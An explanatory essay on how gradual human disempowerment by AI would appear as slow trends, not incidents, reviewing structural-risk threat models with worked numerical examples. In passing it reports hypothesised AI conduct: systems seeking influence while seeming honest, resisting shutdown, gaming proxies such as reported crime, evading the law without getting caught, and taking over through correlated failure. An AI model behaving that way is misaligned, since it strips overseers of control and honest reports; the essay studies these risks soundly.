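# Why gradual human disempowerment by AI would show up as trends and not as incidents

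## What is a structural disempowerment model, and what would it mean for one to predict a trend?

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesised catastrophe that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause without any system malfunctioning or turning on its makers. In this scenario, companies, governments and private people hand work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it, but eventually humans no longer steer the economy, culture or the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the idea, and uses "disempowered" to mean that people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's course as a catastrophe distinct from extinction and collapse, one that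 could happen even while people are alive and materially well off.

### Threat models and their signs

A threat model is a causal account of how AI could lead to catastrophe, specific enough to imply what observers would see along the way. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) compares threat modeling to NASA's planning for a space mission, where engineers study failures that are plausible enough to deserve attention without claiming that any of them must happen. Such models are often conditional. Bales assumes, without arguing for it, that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for people to engage with, then asks what could still go wrong. If those assumptions are false, the model's predictions no longer apply. Dougherty and Pfau, in *Threat Models (AI)*, cite a stricter ideal from the AI researcher Rohin Shah,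 that a threat model should explain both how people come to build AI as capable as humans and how that AI leads to catastrophe. Structural disempowerment models concentrate on the second part. They assume little more about the first than that AI keeps getting more competitive with human work.

A disempowerment model needs observable signs because the catastrophe itself comes too late to serve as evidence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends breaking each scenario into causal steps so that people can assess and mitigate the risk at every stage. Sienicki and Sienicki divide disempowerment into four steps: AI takes over consequential authority, human agency erodes, the realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. They insist that each step needs its own evidence and that support for one does not carry over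 to the rest. Proof that firms are automating quickly, for example, would be relevant to the first step but would not establish the later ones.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, writers on AI risk mostly divided it into accidents and misuse. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, as when a fraudster clones someone's voice to trick a relative. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, structural risk, which is harm that arises because a technology changes the situation in which people act. For example, when AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell, more companies do so, and people lose privacy even though every system works as designed and no company set out to hurt anyone.

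Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to start and widen the war. The example still illustrates their point, because the trains ran properly and nobody misused them.

To tell a structural risk from an accident or misuse, we can imagine replacing one person with somebody better. A more careful engineer may prevent an accident, and a fraudster who loses access to the software can't use it to commit fraud. A structural risk would stay roughly the same, because the next person in the same position faces the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

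The categories overlap, because an accident can have a structural cause. In Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018, the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, therefore treats structure as a way to look at any risk, and warns against asking what proportion of AI risk is structural.

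Structural causes can also produce sudden harm. For example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss AI that helps one state find another's hidden nuclear forces, which could tempt a frightened government to escalate first in a crisis. A structural disempowerment model therefore covers only some structural risks. It is a threat model in which humans lose influence through incentives and competition between institutions, without any system having to malfunction or rebel.

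### Who proposed what

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes machine learning getting better at improving whatever people can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, while people lose the things those numbers stood for. Christiano expected this rather than a sudden takeover by a malicious machine, and thought that "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) imagines a "production web" of companies that automate their own management, trade increasingly with one another and end up beyond the control of their boards. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms of this sort under technology with so many creators that no one is uniquely accountable. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied Darwin's reasoning to AI, arguing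 that systems vary, people copy the ones that perform well, and companies that refuse to cede decisions to AI lose out to those that cede them. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) proposes the accumulative hypothesis, on which many lesser harms, from disinformation to lost jobs, weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues extended these ideas across the economy, culture and states. Their central premise is that institutions have served people largely because they needed people's work and participation.

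Of these accounts, the one by Kulveit and colleagues fits the definition best. Hendrycks expects selection to favour deceptive and power-seeking systems, which makes his account close to a story of rebellion. Kasirzadeh's trigger and the second part of Christiano's essay both allow for sudden breakdowns.

Abrupt models place the loss of control in a short, identifiable episode. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. Her examples include Nick Bostrom's imagined superintelligence that destroys humanity to make more paperclips, and she quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers and AI companies propose to watch for, including scheming, deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. A tester can look for all of these in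 an individual system, but under a structural model every system might pass the tests. Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI faithfully follows the goals its own users gave it.

### Incidents, trend indicators and predictions

An incident is a bounded, datable event, such as the Uber crash, in which people judge that an AI system caused or contributed to harm, though official definitions are stricter. A trend indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly in the same way, and its direction and speed are the evidence. One example is workers' share of national income, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60% of gross domestic product in the United States for over a century. In their scenario, it gradually tends toward zero. A single reading of 58% would prove nothing, but a fall that continued through booms and recessions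 while AI took over more of the work would be evidence for that scenario.

Repeated measurement matters because each step is small. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies this to armed forces, where control could decline so subtly that nobody notices before commanders have given up their authority. It suggests methods akin to time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over years. It also notes that the concept still lacks a formal framework. Without one, it is hard to know what to measure.

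To predict a trend, a model has to specify a quantity, a direction and the conditions under which the direction holds, but not who does what. Critch showed this with three versions of the same story. In the first, software replaces managers before engineers; in the second, it replaces engineers first; and in the third, banks automate themselves rather than fall behind. In every version, automation increases and human control decreases, because competition to produce favors that outcome whatever order the steps come in. A forecaster who accepts the argument could predict the trend correctly while getting every event along the way wrong.

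That generality makes the prediction hard to refute, because it describes a trend without dates. Critch's story, for example, opens with the word "Someday". He has since made a more definite forecast, which is easier to prove wrong than most in this literature. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to advanced AI in a way that ends in extinction, with four-fifths of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040.

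Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, extrapolates present trends and allows only for feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that societies reflect on what is happening to them, mobilise and fight over it, so the real curves should branch, reverse or jump. His objection goes too far if it means that such writers ignore resistance. Christiano expects populist pushes for reform and some states that do slow AI down, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice and coordinate. They doubt that resistance would work, because those who hold back would lose ground to competitors. If the structural models are right, firms and countries that limit AI should lose economic and military weight to those that don't, whereas if Jedlička is right, organised opposition should at some point reverse the indicators themselves.

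### Delegation, influence and leverage

Three quantities are worth tracking. Delegation is the share of tasks or decisions that AI carries out, and it is the easiest to count. Influence, the quantity at stake in disempowerment, is the degree to which outcomes depend on what humans want or decide. Leverage is what humans can obtain by withholding cooperation, such as labour, taxes, votes or consent.

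A hypothetical furniture maker has sixty staff, two of them bookkeepers. The owner gives all the bookkeeping to an AI system, so delegation in that department goes from nothing to 100%. Her influence over the firm doesn't change, because she still decides what to build, whom to pay and when to borrow, can read the accounts, and could hire a bookkeeper again next month. The bookkeepers, however, lose their leverage. A threat to quit before the tax deadline would have won them a raise last year but would win them nothing now. Kulveit and colleagues expect trade unions to lose leverage in the same way once employers have an AI alternative. If, a year later, the owner starts approving the system's recommendations about suppliers and credit without reading them, delegation rises by only a handful of decisions, but her influence falls a long way. The books balance throughout, and nobody has an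 incident to report.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control comes in levels, and a particular person or group always holds it. People can lose control of a lower level, such as the ledger, and keep control of the higher ones, and one group can control a situation that another has lost control of. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, similarly finds that deferring to a chatbot does not in itself mean a person has lost power, and that it need not be a problem.

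A rising count of delegated tasks therefore cannot confirm a structural disempowerment model by itself, because people who expect AI to be useful and harmless predict the same rise. The model's distinctive prediction is that influence and leverage fall as delegation grows and do not come back when people try to recover them. A survey can measure how much of its work a firm has given to AI, but influence is much harder to observe because it depends on what would have happened had people wanted something else. The furniture maker will learn how much influence she has left only when she tries to overrule the system, and until then nothing happens at her firm that anyone would log.

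## How can humans lose influence without any system failing?

The owner of the furniture firm lost influence when she began approving recommendations that she hadn't read. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a whole society could do the same. They use "aligned" broadly, for any system that gives humans what they want, so an economy or a government can be more or less aligned, just as an AI can. Their argument rests on six claims:

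1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thinking to run.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thinking, people lose some of their explicit and implicit hold, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
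4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others.
6. If many of them drift together, humans end up disempowered, and in the worst case can't keep themselves alive.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Explicit control is familiar from voting, consumer boycotts and strikes. Implicit alignment is harder to notice because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen a society without it. One of their examples is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas all work for their own reasons, and she has money to spend mainly because somebody pays her for her work. If she loses that income, the café has no reason to serve her, even though the supply chain works as well as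 before.

Governments have needed people too, as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the social scientist Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed rulers to be more responsive to their citizens. A state that wants a skilled workforce has to pay for schools, and a state that wants a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order.

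Rentier states, which live mostly on outside income such as oil revenue, show what can happen when a government depends less on its citizens for taxes. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have a similar effect. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might still hold elections, but it would lose less by rolling back its citizens' rights.

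The comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials. AI could replace those too, and no country offers a precedent for that. Oil states also differ from other countries in many ways besides tax, so the comparison can't show how much of their politics is due to tax.

Explicit forms of control, such as strikes, boycotts and votes, may not make up for the loss, because much of their power also depends on people being needed. Strikers would lose their leverage the same way the bookkeepers did, and a boycott works only if the customers who join it account for enough of the spending. Voting is more secure because the law protects it. Still, Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could keep voting while their votes mattered less, as politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and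 how to interpret existing law.

### How the economy, culture and the state affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to keep another in check moves the problem from one to the other. If companies stopped paying workers, for example, the state could tax the companies and pay everyone an income. Households could buy coffee again, but they would depend on the state for their money, while the state would no longer depend on them for its taxes. Similarly, a government that regulated AI-made media to protect its citizens would gain power over what they read and believe.

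The influence institutions have on each other can also work against people. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape the law and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers can do the same. Kulveit and colleagues note that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their community. AI systems that write and pass on material could remove that cultural safeguard. A mostly harmless early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company,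 could behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. People did most of the spreading, so the example shows that AI systems can pick up and reproduce a cultural pattern, but not that they can sustain one alone.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may stay rich or become richer while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose communities remain marginal within the states around them. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that feed them.

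Relative disempowerment would be easy to mistake for success. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy with rapid growth and a state with less crime and better public services. In a simplified model they adapted from work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages also rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Several years of rising wages would therefore not refute the theory.

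### Measures that come apart from what people want

Institutions may drift even when the people in charge mean well. Christiano points out that trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and how well they can pursue other goals.

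Organisations deal with this by using proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Profit, for example, is a proxy for how much a company does for its customers. A company can raise profit by making better products, but also by manipulating customers or winning over regulators. Christiano expects manipulation and influence of this kind to dominate eventually, because a system that searches only for profit does not favour better products over other ways of raising it.

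Reported crime has the same weakness. Imagine a town with 1,000 burglaries a year, of which residents report 800. The police adopt an AI system to lower the reported number, and a year later it is 600. The figure would be 600 if burglaries had fallen to 750 and residents reported them at the same rate as before, but also if there were still 1,000 burglaries and the system had found ways to discourage residents from reporting them.

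People can repair a bad proxy for a while. The town could, for instance, ask residents whether they had been burgled. Christiano thinks such repairs will fail once the systems become too complex for humans to follow, because people will then need AI to design the repairs and will have to judge that AI by another proxy. This is the least certain step in his argument. It assumes that the systems become harder to check faster than people get better at checking them, and he gives no evidence about either rate. If he is right, humans could lose influence even without the power-seeking systems he describes in the second part of his essay.

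### Competitive selection

Competition explains why delegation might spread even if many organisations would rather hold back. Hendrycks bases his account on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and traits that affect how fast their carriers spread. These conditions don't require genes, so they could also apply to companies. Companies differ in how much they delegate to AI, a company that automates its purchasing this year will probably still automate it next year, and if automation cuts costs, that company may grow faster than its rivals.

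*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks, treats the pressure to replace people and reduce oversight as a general trend. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is more cautious. It says that selection could become more relevant to AI agents as developers and users discard those that perform badly, and that competition between agents could strengthen the pressure.

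An invented example shows how selection could look from the outside. Suppose that some firms in a market delegate heavily to AI and the rest delegate little. Let x be the heavy delegators' share of all sales, and let s be the amount by which their yearly growth rate exceeds that of the other firms. Then the share changes at the rate

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x)

The term x(1 − x) is close to zero when either group is tiny and largest when the two are equal, so the share rises slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. We can find the share at a given time from the ratio between the two groups' sales, x/(1 − x), which grows exponentially at rate s.

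Suppose the heavy delegators start with 1% of sales and s is 0.5 a year. The ratio of their sales to the other group's starts at 1 to 99 and multiplies by about 1.65 every year. The two groups have equal sales once the ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes ln(99)/0.5, or about 9.2 years. The heavy delegators reach 99% of sales after twice as long, about 18.4 years.

| Years since the start | Heavy delegators' share of sales |
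|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 4.3% |
| 6 | 16.9% |
| 9 | 47.6% |
| 12 | 80.3% |
| 15 | 94.8% |
| 18 | 98.8% |

Almost the whole market changes hands, but the share never rises by more than 12.5 percentage points in a year.

An advantage of 0.5 is very large. With an advantage of 0.05, the heavy delegators would need about 92 years to reach half the market and would never gain more than 1.25 percentage points in a year. The other firms wouldn't have to shrink. If their sales grew by 1% a year, their managers could report record sales nearly every year. After 92 years these firms would be about two and a half times as large, although their share of the market would have fallen from 99% to 50%.

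In real markets, firms also copy successful rivals, which would speed up the shift to AI. But some customers may prefer to deal with people, and delegation may stop being profitable beyond a certain point, so the curve could flatten long before 99%. The equation also describes only delegation, not influence. It shows how AI could take over a market's work without any firm changing its policy.

### Why there would be nothing to report

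Hendrycks describes a company whose AI has written targeted advertisements for a year from detailed human instructions. The results are good, so the company saves time by asking for a whole campaign based on past successes. Later it gives the AI access to a bank account and the power to hire people, because the AI needs these to carry out its plans. Staff check its work carefully at first, but after months without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. The AI never malfunctions, and the company hands over more because of its clean record, so in this story a lack of incidents speeds up the process.

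It would also be hard to find a victim. In Critch's production web, the companies give the workers they replace very generous retirement packages and sell goods to everyone else at very low prices. He points out that this would make it difficult to bring a legal case against them, because antitrust policy relies on the consumer welfare standard, a test of whether a company's conduct harms consumers, and here consumers benefit from the low prices.

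There would also be no obvious culprit. Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter much who is in front. Similarly, if one company in the production web were shut down, its competitors would take over its business. One could say that many companies each played a part in the outcome, or that competitive pressure caused it. Critch regards these as compatible descriptions of the same events.

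The process would have no clear date either. In the example with numbers, the heavy delegators pass 50% of sales early in the tenth year, but the firms do nothing different that day. We could say the market changed hands at 50%, but 30% or 80% would be just as reasonable.

This reasoning covers only the lawful part of the process. Hendrycks also expects less responsible companies to relax their AI's instructions from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law", and to do better as a result. The profit-seeking companies Christiano describes eventually turn to extortion and theft. Crimes have victims and dates, so if selection favours AI that commits them, some of the damage should appear in court records, unless by then the police are also suppressing complaints.

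### Would aligned advisers stop it?

In the account so far, nobody both sees where things are heading and has the power to stop them. Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that somebody would. If AI systems are truthful and serve their users, leaders can ask them what will happen and get an honest answer. Davidson thinks that only a few dozen people would control the leading states and AI companies, and that they could agree to hold back once their AI advisers had warned them. He compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player could gain by cheating in any single round, but the players can keep cooperating because they will meet again.

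Davidson also doubts that humans would lose their economic power. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies, land and shares, and AI could invest on their behalf. Governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. He accepts that most people might lose influence as wealth and power collect in the hands of a few, but he finds it implausible that everyone would. He guesses that this outcome, if AI is aligned, is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

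Kulveit, who co-wrote the original paper, replied in the comments. His main question was whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI served the state as an institution, officials might end up signing whatever it drafted. If it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. He gave the example of Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, which still collects money in the name of a king who now has very little say over it.

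Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. This precedent is a problem for a theory of silent decline, because it suggests that powerful people who notice their influence slipping may fight to keep it, and those fights would be incidents.

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit said his argument holds if an aligned AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He conceded that it fails if an aligned AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson answered that even if AI were aligned only in the first sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

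Honest advice might also focus on efficiency and overlook autonomy. In *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that the gains from efficiency are immediate and easy to count, while the loss of autonomy is neither. He uses "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others turn against you. For example, American manufacturers moved production abroad because it was cheaper, and Ngo says that most US military supply chains now depend on China. He acknowledges the argument that trade makes war less likely by making it more expensive, but replies that the United States depends on Chinese industry much more than China depends on American industry.

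An honest adviser could have told each manufacturer, correctly, that moving its factory would save money. The harm becomes visible only when someone considers all the moves together and asks what would happen in a war. A firm's accounts don't record its workers' lost leverage either. Still, a good adviser could assess the combined effect and warn people without being asked. Ngo explains why people might fail to ask about the long-term harm, but doesn't show that they would ignore a clear warning.

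Suppose that after the warning, firms with 90% of a market agree to limit delegation, while the remaining 10% refuse and keep their growth advantage of 0.5. The firms that refused will have half the market in about 4.4 years. This takes 9.2 years if only 1% refuse, and 13.8 years if only 0.1% refuse. Persuading more firms to join delays the outcome but doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, the members have to remove the advantage, for example by taxing heavy delegators until delegation no longer pays.

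A government can do this within its own borders, which supports Davidson's view, but it is much harder between countries. In one of Critch's stories, countries with loose rules attract automated companies and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could stop selection, but says it would have to be unprecedented.

Davidson described how coordination could fail. Each country would want to inspect its rivals' AI before trusting it, but would refuse to let rivals see its own training data and code. Companies might find that customers prefer AI that flatters them, and stop selling truthful AI. One of the paper's authors added that leaders might struggle to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, and that some might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stayed rich and powerful for a century and their AI then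 took over. Davidson found the case for coordination failing stronger than he had expected, but still thought failure unlikely, because leaders and employees would have good reasons to want truthful AI and relatively few of them would need to agree.

Nobody in this exchange had much evidence beyond analogies. Davidson's objection is a reason to doubt that all humans would lose influence, at least if AI is well aligned and a few people can coordinate. It gives much less reason to think that everyone else would keep theirs. He finds it more convincing that markets and competition would gradually disempower most people while those who own capital and control AI keep their power. That wouldn't require a malfunction or a coup either. He also argues that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond. However, the people with the most reason to respond may have little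 bargaining power left by then.

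## Do all these models rule out discrete incidents?

No structural model predicts that AI will stop causing accidents. Cars will still crash and chatbots will still give bad advice while humans lose influence. The models differ on whether any incident would cause that loss, mark it or reveal it, and only some predict that none would.

### Drift that no event marks

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects no agreed moment of failure, partly because informed people could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and the forces taking control away from them would look much like corporate lobbying. Critics could object to the AI systems' purposes, and others could answer that those of shareholders and corrupt officials are just as bad. Much of the public would vaguely sense that something was wrong but couldn't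 point to a particular event.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that disempowerment doesn't have to come from a single advance in AI, because many small changes in how institutions work could add up to it. Sienicki and Sienicki also think that permanent disempowerment could grow out of accumulated dependence, without an acute disaster at the start.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an equally quiet mechanism, in which institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive and hand more decisions to AI. People lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and eventually they can't contest the AI's decisions. For example, a city council might let an AI system draw up its budget every year for fifteen years. The councillors would keep the legal right to reject the budget, but by then none of them would know how to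 write another. They could hire and train budget staff if they noticed the problem in time, so the loss would become permanent only if nobody tried before retraining became impractical.

Incidents could still happen in this city. If the system counted a grant twice, the council would correct the total and carry on, but nobody could tell from the error who controls the budget.

### A build-up that ends in collapse

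Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis does require an event. In it, lesser harms wear down society's ability to absorb shocks until a trigger causes a collapse. She compares the build-up to climate change, where each emission seems minor, and the collapse to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

Her method is systems analysis, which traces how trouble in one part of a system affects the others. A disturbance, such as a bug in one AI model, spreads to other systems that depend on the model and grows as they build on its errors. Past a critical threshold, the whole network changes abruptly. In the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligence starts the disturbance and can reach every important part of society. In the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each damage a few parts, and damage to one part worsens the damage to others.

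Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals have used hacked household devices to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People no longer trust one another enough to restore order, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

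This account predicts many incidents. The identity thefts and break-ins in the scenario all have dates and victims, and people take them for isolated breaches until they notice a pattern. Someone who counted them would have good reason to worry well before the blackouts.

But the count alone would not show how fragile society had become. Suppose a country can absorb a shock of up to 100 units, AI-related damage lowers this limit by 5 units a year, and the worst shock each year measures 42 units. After eleven years the limit is 45, so the country still copes. After twelve it is 40, and the country collapses under a shock no bigger than the one it survived the year before. Investigators who studied only the last shock would find nothing unusual about it.

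One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but much weaker evidence that a collapse would be irreversible, since most of those economies recovered.

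Writers sometimes merge the accumulative hypothesis with gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* defines gradual loss of control as an accumulation of disruptions that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe. It also describes the risk as having no single defining event, and illustrates it with the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford basic necessities. These descriptions are compatible if the trigger is only the last of many causes. But the two hypotheses imply different observations, because the accumulative hypothesis requires a collapse, while Kulveit and colleagues could be right even if one never happened.

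### Automation that fails all at once

The second part of Christiano's essay also ends in an event. Developers train AI by searching through an enormous number of possible behaviours and keeping whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence would score well too, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Developers could try to favour systems that seem honest and straightforward, but unless their tests are very good, this would only reward influence-seeking systems for seeming honest. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems.

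In Christiano's scenario, AI systems would at first gain influence by being useful. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist being shut down. Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together.

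He expects this to happen when society is vulnerable, such as during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock causes a few systems to fail, and their failures add to the disturbance. More systems then face conditions unlike those in their training, and fail too. The influence-seeking systems also have less reason to cooperate, because their influence now depends more on who holds power after the catastrophe than on their place in existing institutions. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one they would have to live with powerful systems that they probably couldn't remove.

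Christiano's account is only partly structural, because some of the systems in it turn against people. But he thinks the slow drift in the first part of his essay could lead to the sudden collapse in the second, so years without a disaster would not tell us which ending to expect.

### How good repairs can remove the warnings

Governments may be unwilling to pay for expensive precautions until they see a clear warning shot, a failure big enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. Christiano points out that if people are good at fixing small failures early, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

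Suppose every shipping company uses the same AI scheduling system, and it has 100 faults. Ninety-five show up in everyday use, and five show up only when a crisis closes many ports at once. Engineers repair each of the ninety-five the first time it delays a shipment. Reported failures fall almost to zero, so the companies trust the system more and dismiss the staff who used to schedule by hand. If the engineers had been slower, one of the ninety-five might have held up a country's imports for a week, and the inquiry might have found the other five. Instead, those five first appear during a crisis, at every company at the same time.

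Repairs are still worth making because they remove real dangers, and engineers who investigate the cause of each small failure may also find the rare faults. The problem arises when small and large failures have different causes, or when systems behave well only while people can correct them.

If small disruptions wear down resilience, as Kasirzadeh argues, preventing them makes collapse less likely, and a medium-sized disaster does lasting damage as well as giving a warning. A fall in the number of incidents would be a good sign in her model, but in Christiano's it could mean either that the systems had become safer or that only the worst faults were left.

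### Events that reveal a loss

Christiano also describes a version without obvious destruction. As armies, police forces and bureaucracies automate, human control comes to depend on a complicated system. One day military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect. They panic and try to regain control, but their new orders have no effect either.

Historians could date this event precisely, but the date would mark when the leaders discovered they had lost control. The loss itself happened earlier, perhaps over many years. The leaders found out only when they first wanted something that the systems wouldn't do. If they had asked only for things that the systems would have done anyway, they would still believe they were in charge. The furniture maker can likewise believe she is in charge until she tries to overrule her software.

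Most discoveries of this kind would be less dramatic. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government's AI systems may become too complex for people to review without more AI. An oversight board's members might realise during a routine meeting that they can't check a decision without trusting a second system, which they can't check either. They would learn a lot about how much influence they have, but they might not think of the discovery as an incident.

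### Would people let it happen quietly?

Jedlička thinks the gradual models leave out dampening feedback, in which a change provokes a response that slows it. For example, people who lose their jobs to AI might vote for limits on automation. He doubts that humans would lose influence without resisting.

Jedlička supports this with historical examples. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and creative workers have gone on strike to demand protection from it. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He imagines societies dividing into "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods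 depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost out to it.

In his view, AI's future could branch because countries have different institutions. For example, the European Union's tradition of protecting workers might soften the effects of job losses, while China's government could tightly control both the technology and public discussion of it. AI's future could also reverse if a movement won strong enough restrictions, or jump if a revolt broke out, since even the people involved in revolts often fail to foresee them.

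Jedlička calls the most extreme reaction a "social singularity". This is a break in how society behaves because people expect a technological singularity, a hypothetical threshold in AI development such as explosive growth in machine intelligence. Protests and regulatory delays count only if the response becomes powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. He compares the role of belief to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. With AI, the expectation could instead prevent the outcome, because people who fear losing control might act in time to keep it. A social singularity could therefore come before a technological one, which might never happen.

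Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries on the way to collapse, and leaves open when dampening feedback would stop containing the damage. In her account, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but expect AI-powered security forces to predict unrest and shut it down. Both accounts therefore include conflict but assume that people who resist will usually lose. Jedlička is right that this assumption needs more support.

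His own evidence is mixed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. This makes his view hard to refute as well, because even after a long decline in human influence, he could say that the revolt was still to come.

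### What happens to the trend prediction

The critique most weakens the idea of a single, smooth worldwide decline. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global and permanent, but countries could follow different paths for a long time. If people lost influence in half of them and gained as much in the other half, a worldwide average would show no change. Researchers would have to track countries separately and expect human influence to rise in some of them.

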